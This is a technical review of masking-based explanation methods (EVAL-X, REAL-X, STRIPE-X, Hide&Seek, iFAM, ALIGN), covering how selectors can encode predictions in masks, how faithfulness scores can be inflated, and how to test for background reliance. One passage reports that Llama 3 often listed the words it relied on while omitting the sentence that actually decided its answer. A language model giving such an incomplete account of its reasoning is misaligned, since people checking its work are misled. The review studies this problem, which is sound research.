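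### EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose an evaluator, EVAL-X, that never trains on the selector's masks. The check has four steps:

1. For each training example, flip a fair coin for every feature.
2. Replace the features that come up tails with the filler.
3. Train the evaluator to predict the label from the rest.
4. Freeze the evaluator, give it the inputs as masked by the selector, and compare its accuracy with that of the jointly trained predictor.

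With η for the evaluator's parameters and r for the random mask, the training objective is

$$\min_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\left[-\log q_\eta(y \mid r \odot x)\right]$$

The coin flips are independent of the label, so the mask contains no code for the evaluator to learn. An ideal evaluator outputs the true probability of each class given the values of the kept features. The table shows the results on digits. BASE-X is a joint method that Jethani and colleagues built as a control, and REAL-X is their remedy, described below.

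| System | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same masks |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator's 11.4% for L2X is about what a program would score by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set.

However, selecting the evaluator's training pixels by fair coin flips is a poor choice for testing small masks. The flips keep 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator almost never trains on an image with as few as 100 pixels, let alone one. Its low scores may partly reflect this unfamiliarity. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel cannot identify a digit 96% of the time, but the sizes of the other drops are less certain. Drawing a random selection rate for each training example, across the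 range of the masks under test, would reduce this problem.

Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator, EVAL-X, on artificial data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models, with differences in the area under the ROC curve of at most 0.027. However, the subsets of 11 features are far easier to cover than those of 784 pixels.

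### What EVAL-X can miss

A drop in accuracy is a weak signal of encoding when the mask keeps real evidence. This table gives exact results for three masks in the hospital example. The last column shows how much information about the outcome, in nats, the choice of mask adds to the kept values.

| Mask keeps | Accuracy, joint predictor | Accuracy, ideal EVAL-X | Log loss, ideal EVAL-X | Information in the choice |
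|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant picture | 90% | 90% | 0.441 | 0.102 |
| The relevant picture and troponin | 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 |
| Always the heart image | 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0 |

The first mask encodes the prediction, but its accuracy under EVAL-X doesn't fall. The evaluator still predicts the right class but is less confident, which raises its log loss from 0.325 to 0.441. Anyone using EVAL-X should therefore report log loss as well as accuracy. Accuracy shows the same weakness on the artificial data of Jethani and colleagues. INVASE kept the control feature for less than half of the inputs, but its accuracy under EVAL-X was only 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than that of its own predictor.

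Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. Below that optimum there is no such guarantee. The encoding mask in the first row has a better log loss than the mask in the third row, which hides nothing about how it was chosen. Their stricter score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of the information in the choice:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = -\text{(EVAL-X log loss)} - \alpha \times \text{(information in the choice)}$$

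With α = 20, the value they use, the three masks score −2.48, −0.33 and −0.61, so the encoding mask scores lowest. Estimating the extra term requires another network to predict which mask the selector chose, with and without the label. For two equally common classes, a score below −0.69 indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate. A higher score is less conclusive, because no single α is large enough to detect every weak encoding.

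Encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a 2024 language model, to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They also told it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but not the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective was correct.

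A method can also be designed to score well on EVAL-X without explaining how the classifier works. On movie reviews, Hsia and colleagues used only a classifier's predicted label to select the words in each review most typical of that label. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten of these words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. The words may be fair evidence about the review, but they were chosen without any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. A good EVAL-X score therefore shows that the kept values predict the label, but not that the model used them.

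Standard faithfulness scores can also be inflated without changing the explanations they evaluate. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a program that recognised masked reviews and changed the classifier's confidence on them. This raised comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions on complete reviews and the explanations of those predictions stayed the same. A jointly trained predictor may also be able to recognise masked inputs.

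### REAL-X, a selector trained against the evaluator

REAL-X uses the same idea during training. The predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and the selector learns which features to keep for that predictor:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid r \odot x)\right], \qquad \min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid m \odot x) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_0\right]$$

Here r is random, m comes from the selector, and ‖m‖₀ is the number of features kept. The selector's loss never changes the predictor, so the two cannot jointly learn to encode the prediction in the mask. This separation also prevents interlocking. But the predictor must handle every possible subset of features, not just the useful ones.

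On the artificial data, REAL-X kept the control feature for every input, while the joint methods kept it for 24% to 62% of inputs. REAL-X was about one point less accurate than INVASE on two datasets and equally accurate on the third. On digits, it was 4.0 points less accurate than the full-input baseline. EVAL-X then scored the REAL-X masks 7.1 points lower than REAL-X's own predictor did. A shared code cannot explain that gap. More likely, the selector found masks that exploited errors peculiar to one predictor, which a second network trained in the same way didn't make.

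Jethani and colleagues also trained the four systems to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. All four were at least 73.0% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the full-input baseline. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X did better than the three joint methods, whose accuracy fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to chance because about half of the images were normal.

Two radiologists then ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The REAL-X masks tended to follow the edges of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The ranking measures plausibility, but it usefully supplements the EVAL-X result because the radiologists could not have known any code linking the masks to the predictions.

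REAL-X can still encode the prediction if the permitted mask is too small. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulated task, it hid the control feature on at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on images made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and so hid the colour.

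In the hospital example, if the mask may keep only one item, keeping the relevant picture gives the lowest log loss, even under an ideal evaluator. If the mask may keep two, it can also show troponin. So a larger mask is worth trying when the log loss under EVAL-X is clearly higher than the full-input baseline's.

### Filling the gaps with random values

A constant filler makes codes easy because it marks exactly which features are missing. Senetaire and colleagues also argue that it makes the REAL-X predictor hard to train, since the ideal prediction can change abruptly when a feature takes the filler value. Their alternative is multiple imputation. The system fills the missing features several times with plausible random values, classifies each completed input and averages the predictions:

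$$p(y \mid x, m) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Each completed input x̃ keeps the selected features and fills in the missing ones by sampling from a model of their possible values. A simple model copies the missing values from a randomly chosen example.

To test for encoding, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. Any pixel kept from the clothing is a mistake, and may be part of a code. With about 10% of the pixels kept, multiple imputation selected fewer clothing pixels than either a constant filler or the REAL-X approach, with no loss of accuracy. The test would miss a code made of pixels inside the digit's half. On photographs of smiling faces, multiple imputation and a constant filler performed about equally well.

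The two groups disagree about constant fillers. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value outside the range of the data, and their proofs assume one, but they used zero in their experiments. On one artificial dataset, Senetaire and colleagues found that both accuracy and feature selection became much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1.

Ellinson and colleagues' Hide&Seek also uses random fillers but trains the selector and the predictor together. It blends each feature with a random value of the same feature from the data, giving the random value more weight where the mask is lower. It found the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases. Its area under the ROC curve for predicting real credit card defaults was 0.770, compared with 0.771 for INVASE and 0.756 for REAL-X. Its masks are soft, so a feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected but can still influence the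 prediction.

Masked inputs can look like real ones and still leak the label. Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is impossible in an ideal version with binary masks and fillers drawn from the true distribution given the kept features, because masked inputs then look real. But suppose the label equals the first of two independent, fair coin flips. The selector always hides the first coin and keeps the second only when it matches the label. A new random flip replaces each hidden coin. The second coin, which was unrelated to the label in the original data, now matches it 75% of the time, but the masked inputs still look like two fair, independent coins.

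With random fillers, a mask that encodes the prediction never has the lowest total loss in this example, whatever the value of λ. Its loss is 0.562 + 0.5λ, compared with λ for keeping the first coin and 0.693 for keeping nothing.

### Correlations that the selector creates

The second coin is an example of a more general problem. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that selection can create a correlation that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose periods are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the selector happens to keep them more often in positive ones, the predictor learns that a period means "positive". This rewards the selector for keeping even more periods in positive reviews. Removing misleading features from the dataset beforehand cannot prevent this.

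Their first experiment trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these nearly random fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on complete reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. The predictor trained on fragments was less accurate on validation data. Nothing in the selector's training encouraged it to encode the labels, so much of the 95% was probably memorisation of the training reviews.

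An attack on the trained predictor gives better evidence. The attacker is a second selector, with its own mask $m_A$, that searches a review for words that make the predictor output a wrong class, $y_A$:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\; -\log p_\theta(y_A \mid m_A \odot x), \qquad y_A \ne y$$

If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can keep a period from a negative review. The remedy adds a term to the predictor's loss that trains it to give all n classes equal probability on whatever the attacker selects:

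$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(c \mid m_A \odot x)$$

The attacker trains in alternation with the other two networks. On beer reviews, the attack succeeded very often against Lei and colleagues' method. With the extra term, it succeeded about 50% of the time, as expected if the attacker could find only neutral words.

The remedy makes codes less rewarding but doesn't forbid them. In the three-class position code, the attacker would keep the third word of reviews that aren't positive. The predictor would then receive the same signal with two different targets, and its confidence in "positive" would fall from 0.95 to about 0.64. The three words of genuine evidence would have a lower total loss than the code for any λ below about 1.7, assuming the attacker finds no similar words in other reviews. Real reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker will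 sometimes select genuine evidence. For two classes, Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor's confidence in such evidence should still be at least 0.75, as long as the evidence is at least as common in reviews of the matching class as in reviews of the other.

The table shows results with about 10% of the text selected. Each pair gives accuracy, then token F1 against human rationales.

| Data | Lei and colleagues' method | With the attacker |
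|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 79.7 / 48.8 | 82.8 / 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 82.9 / 63.7 | 86.3 / 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 84.7 / 58.7 | 86.6 / 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5 / 47.1 | 97.5 / 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 97.5 / 33.5 | 97.0 / 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0 / 31.6 | 96.5 / 36.4 |

F1 also rose in all six beer experiments with larger masks, and accuracy did not fall in any of them. On hotel service, F1 rose by 13.6 points while accuracy fell by half a point, so selecting by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the model with the worse rationales. Every text result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

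## Checking which features the classifier now relies on

Even when a mask keeps real evidence and encodes nothing itself, the classifier may rely on the wrong part of the image. Accuracy on ordinary test data often doesn't reveal this, because the test images contain the same misleading cues as the training images.

An experiment on 200 bird species shows that accuracy on ordinary photographs can hide how much a classifier relies on the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary photographs and on the same birds with new backgrounds (*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, 2025, the original title of their iFAM paper). All three classifiers in the table start from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels.

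| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with pretrained layers frozen | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 with all layers fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| iFAM with 16 parts | 90.6% | 86.2% |

Fine-tuning every layer raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.4 points and lowered it on photographs with new backgrounds by 8.2. Anyone choosing a classifier by its accuracy on ordinary photographs would therefore pick the one that depends most on the background. iFAM was 1.0 point less accurate on ordinary photographs but 17.8 points more accurate on those with new backgrounds, so it would be more accurate overall if more than about 5% of photographs had new backgrounds.

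A mask objective can also make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier must detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and most patients with the condition already have a drainage tube. Keeping only the tube uses 2% of the image and gives a classification loss of 0.30. Keeping only the lung uses 20% and gives a loss of 0.25. With a penalty of λ times the share of the image kept, the tube has the lower total loss whenever λ is above about 0.28. The selector then keeps the tube, and the classifier fails on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

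### How iFAM finds the object

iFAM consists of two vision transformers that train together using only class labels:

1. The first transformer reads the whole image and compares the features of each patch with learned prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for K object parts and the background.
2. It assigns each patch to one part or to the background, then merges the K parts into a single mask of zeros and ones.
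3. The second transformer classifies the image from the kept patches alone.
4. Gradients from the second transformer's loss pass back to the first through the straight-through estimator.

The first transformer has its own classification loss, plus terms that favour a background near the edges of the image and make the part prototypes differ from each other. Training also drops each part with probability 0.3, so the second transformer can't depend on one informative part.

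The shaping terms are a large part of why the mask excludes the background. With a single part, iFAM was 89.0% accurate on ordinary bird photographs and 84.2% accurate on new backgrounds. Without the shaping terms, the figures were 90.3% and 80.2%. Training the mask on class labels alone therefore gave higher accuracy on the ordinary test but let in more of the background.

### Matching and random backgrounds

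Aniraj and colleagues also trained iFAM on ImageNet-1k and tested it on a nine-class benchmark of objects pasted onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other.

| Test images | DINOv2, same size | iFAM's first stage alone | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 84.6% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Nine classes, original images | 98.1% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
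| Nine classes, matching backgrounds | 93.1% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Nine classes, random backgrounds | 87.1% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Matching minus random, points | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The matching backgrounds control for the effect of cutting and pasting. Cutting out an object and pasting it onto another background lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 5.0 points even when the new background suited the class. Accuracy was 11.0 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original images, and attributing that whole drop to the background would overstate its effect.

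The smaller gap here came from a 4.0-point gain in accuracy on random backgrounds. A gap can also shrink because accuracy on matching backgrounds falls, which would not be an improvement. Some of the gain may come from differences in training, because Aniraj and colleagues used published results or weights for their baselines where they could. The first stage alone is a closer comparison, and its gap was still more than twice iFAM's.

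### Worst groups

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background a classifier handles worst. In the training data of Waterbirds, a common benchmark for it, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on the worst group. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), which tests a new attention design on Waterbirds, computes the average by weighting each group by its share of the training data. With that weighting, a classifier that is right on 99% of birds with the usual background and 60% of the rest scores 97%. Similarly, a ResNet-50 in Aniraj and colleagues' comparison had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

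The next table compares iFAM with a fully fine-tuned transformer of the same size. In MetaShift, the training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while all the test photographs were taken indoors. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the "hard cases" are a subset without drainage tubes. The X-ray scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance.

| Dataset | Baseline, average | Baseline, hard cases | iFAM, average | iFAM, hard cases |
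|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 8 parts | 98.6% | 95.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| MetaShift, 4 parts | 84.7% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| Chest X-rays, 8 parts | 92.6 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 65.9 |

The X-ray baseline did very well on average but was close to guessing when no tube was visible. iFAM did better on those cases, but its score of 65.9 is still poor, and a model trained with hand-drawn outlines of the condition reached 82.0. Aniraj and colleagues say that iFAM halved the error on Waterbirds, from 6.0% to 3.0%. The reduction was closer to a quarter compared with the fully fine-tuned baseline, which had an error of 4.2%.

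The MetaShift result depends heavily on the number of parts. With eight parts instead of four, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.8%, because one part mostly covered indoor furnishings that appear with cats. Accuracy also varied erratically with the part dropout rate: 86.0% at 0, 82.0% at 0.1, 88.6% at 0.3 and 84.3% at 0.5. This suggests that chance accounts for several percentage points, so small differences on MetaShift deserve little weight.

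### Removing a bad part after training

Because the second transformer can't use hidden patches, a user who finds a misleading part can remove it without retraining. Each part tends to cover the same kind of content across the dataset, so inspecting a few images may be enough to see what it covers. Removing the furnishings part raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 78.8% to 81.7%. On the X-rays, one part covered the centre of the chest, where tubes are common and collapsed lungs are rare. Removing it raised the hard-case score from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered the average from 92.1 to 90.6.

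A second correction removes individual patches that fit their part badly. A patch with features h, assigned to part k with prototype $p_k$, becomes background if

$$d(h, p_k) > \tau_k^q$$

where d is a distance and $\tau_k^q$ is the value that a share q of the part's training patches fall below. With q = 99%, the rule would remove about 1% of each part on the training images, and more on images with unfamiliar objects. Combining the two corrections raised the hard-case scores to 83.0% on MetaShift and 69.0 on the X-rays. On ImageNet-1k, removing badly fitting patches lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1% and left the gap between matching and random backgrounds at 2.4 points.

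The gains from removing parts are probably a little too high, because Aniraj and colleagues removed each of the eight parts in turn and compared the results on the same worst-group score that they report. Choosing the part on one set of images and measuring the gain on another would give a fairer estimate.

### An outside test of iFAM

Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, retrained iFAM with its official code and default settings, using both four and eight parts. They closely reproduced its Waterbirds result, with a worst-group accuracy of 96.1%. Their own method crops images around the regions that a small pretrained transformer attends to, without training the attention for each task.

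On cats and dogs, iFAM with four parts reached a worst-group accuracy of only 72.1% when Rammohan and colleagues retested it, compared with the 88.6% that Aniraj and colleagues reported. The two tests probably differ, since Rammohan and colleagues reversed the link between animal and setting at test time. Frozen DINOv2 also had a much lower average accuracy in the retest, 68.5% compared with 83.2%. iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points higher than that baseline's in the retest and 16.0 points higher in the original test.

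Rammohan and colleagues also built a harder test with eight animal classes, in which no class appears in the same context in both training and testing. A simple classifier on a frozen DINOv2 of the same size was 70.3% accurate on its worst class, compared with 68.8% for iFAM with four parts and 63.5% with eight. Rammohan and colleagues conclude that attention trained on one dataset overfits to it. Overfitting in the classifier is another possible cause, because iFAM fine-tunes a whole transformer and the training data include only 57 zebras and 90 sheep. Testing a fully fine-tuned transformer without a mask would distinguish between the two explanations.

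They also found that iFAM was less accurate on birds far from the centre of the photograph. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 100% on the most central 1% of test birds to 81.8% on the least central 1%. Two birds probably account for that whole drop, since each subset has only 58 images and 81.8% is nine correct out of eleven. Larger subsets give a safer estimate of the drop, from 96.6% on the most central tenth to 92.3% on the least central tenth. The training term that places the background near the edges may contribute, because it encourages the mask to remove whatever is there.

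### How ALIGN steers the classifier

ALIGN, by Hong and colleagues, uses a matching term to pull the classifier's saliency map towards the learned mask, without hiding any of the image. The classifier is a ResNet-18, and the mask network has just three convolutional blocks. The classifier is first trained alone, and then the two networks take turns training for 100 iterations. In the mask network's loss, the penalties on mask size and abrupt edges have weights of 10 and 1. In the classifier's loss, the matching term has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the dataset.

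The classifier's loss also has a term for blended images, with the same weight as the matching term. It mixes two images of the same class, $\tilde{x} = \beta x_i + (1-\beta)x_j$, and adds

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) + \lVert \beta\Phi(x_i) + (1-\beta)\Phi(x_j) - \Phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1 + \lVert \Phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1$$

where Φ is the saliency map. The first part rewards correct classification of the blend, the second makes its saliency map resemble a blend of the original two, and the third keeps the map small. Hong and colleagues adapted this term from DRE, an earlier method for keeping explanations stable when the data change.

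### ALIGN at home and elsewhere

Hong and colleagues trained ALIGN separately on each of eight image collections. Four are from VLCS, a set of photographs in five classes, and four are from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. They tested each model on held-out images from its own collection and on the other three collections in the same set. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, relative to a plain classifier.

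| Training collection | Change on the same collection | Average change on the other three | Range on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | +1.56 | −0.10 | −2.54 to +1.22 |
| LabelMe | −0.57 | +5.98 | +5.00 to +6.59 |
| Caltech101 | +0.25 | +2.43 | −2.08 to +6.01 |
| SUN09 | +1.67 | −2.94 | −7.60 to +2.41 |
| Location 38 | +5.73 | +10.32 | +2.95 to +24.26 |
| Location 43 | −3.88 | −4.65 | −9.05 to −1.51 |
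| Location 46 | +4.58 | −1.55 | −12.22 to +5.28 |
| Location 100 | +2.07 | −1.46 | −2.44 to +0.07 |

Accuracy on the training collection poorly predicted accuracy on the other collections. Of the six models that gained accuracy on their training collection, four lost accuracy on average on the others. The LabelMe model lost slightly on its training collection but gained at least 5 points on every other one. The SUN09 model gained 1.67 points on its training collection but fell from 73.37% to 65.77% on Caltech101.

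When trained on location 43, ALIGN was less accurate than the plain classifier at that location (72.47% versus 76.35%) and at all three others. Hong and colleagues attribute losses at the training location to masks that omit relevant features, which follows from the lost-information inequality. But ALIGN's classifier still receives the whole image, so for this explanation to hold, the matching term would have to discourage the classifier from using those features. Both faithfulness scores improved slightly for location 43 even though accuracy fell.

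The cross-domain results are weaker than Hong and colleagues suggest when they state that ALIGN consistently outperforms six strong baselines both within and across domains. ALIGN beat the plain classifier in 8 of 12 transfers between VLCS collections, but in only 6 of 12 between wildlife locations. One wildlife transfer, from location 38 to location 100, gained 24.26 points. Across the other 11 wildlife transfers, ALIGN averaged about 1.5 points below the plain classifier. ALIGN did better on area under the ROC curve, leading in 8 of the 12 wildlife transfers.

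These tests also can't show which feature caused a change in performance, because the collections may differ in lighting, framing and class frequency as well as in background. A background swap changes little apart from the background.

### What the ALIGN ablation can show

To test whether the learned mask matters, Hong and colleagues report results for a version of ALIGN without the matching term. Its accuracy, area under the curve, sufficiency and comprehensiveness match DRE's to two decimal places on all eight collections. Separate training runs would almost never agree on all 32 numbers. Without the matching term, the mask no longer affects the classifier, so Hong and colleagues may have considered the two methods equivalent and reused DRE's results.

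The ablation therefore adds no evidence beyond the comparison with DRE. If the two methods differ in anything else, such as the details of the blending term or the training schedule, the effect of that difference is wrongly attributed to the mask. A valid ablation would set the matching weight to zero in ALIGN's code, keep everything else the same and repeat the run with several seeds.

Two other versions replace the learned mask with a fixed one. One uses masks from a general-purpose segmentation model. On all four VLCS collections, it was less accurate than using no guidance, although Hong and colleagues conclude that even these fixed masks help. The other uses each pixel's brightness as the mask. On VOC2007, it was 86.90% accurate, compared with 86.91% for ALIGN. Brightness has little to do with where the object is, so a gain in accuracy on that collection is not evidence that the classifier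 learned to rely on the right object.

The tables contain other duplicates. One baseline, IRM, has the same four scores on VOC2007 and SUN09. In a test with blurred backgrounds, ALIGN's accuracy and area under the curve with the learned mask are also the same on both collections. At least some of these entries are probably copying errors, so the SUN09 results need a rerun before anyone relies on them.

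### A test procedure

The following procedure compares a jointly trained model with its full-input baseline.

1. Train the baseline with the same pretrained weights, image size, trainable layers and number of seeds. Whether the pretrained layers were frozen changed accuracy on new bird backgrounds by 8.2 points, as much as many mask objectives do.

2. Measure both models on ordinary test data. For a model that works with and without its mask, record both accuracies.

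3. Paste the test objects onto matching backgrounds and onto random ones. Report both accuracies as well as the gap between them.

4. Label a test set by class and suspected cue, such as X-rays with and without tubes, and measure each combination. Report how many images each contains. At 90% accuracy, a group of 100 images has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, so compare the two models on the same named group as well as on their respective worst groups.

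5. List the images on which the masked and unmasked predictions differ, and inspect a random sample of them. Note what the mask removed and which prediction was right.

6. Test any suspected cue by removing or replacing it in new images. A region that looks suspicious in a mask may have little effect on the prediction.

Step 5 matters because average accuracy doesn't show changes that cancel out. On images with swapped backgrounds, Formby and colleagues' masked predictions were 2.66 percentage points more accurate than their unmasked ones, or about 27 more correct answers per 1,000 images. The mask could have corrected 27 errors and caused none, or corrected 127 and caused 100. In the second case, it would often be removing evidence that the classifier needs.

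Individual examples can mislead in the same way. Formby and colleagues show an image of a jay on a beach that the baseline classified as a sea lion. Their model classified it correctly with and without the mask. But their model's accuracy on these images without the mask was almost the same as the baseline's, so joint training must have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

Step 5 works best for models trained on both masked and complete inputs. iFAM's second transformer was trained only on masked images, and ALIGN's classifier only on complete ones, so comparing the model's normal predictions with the baseline's is safer for these designs.

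The combined results suggest what to investigate next:

| Ordinary data | Swapped backgrounds or hard groups | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Better | The model relies less on a misleading cue | Confirm by changing the cue directly |
| Worse | Better | The cue helped on familiar data | Estimate how often it will fail in use |
| Same or better | Worse | The model relies more on a misleading cue | Find the cue in the masks and remove it |
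| Worse | Worse | The mask drops real evidence, or training failed | Try a larger mask, a lower λ or new seeds |
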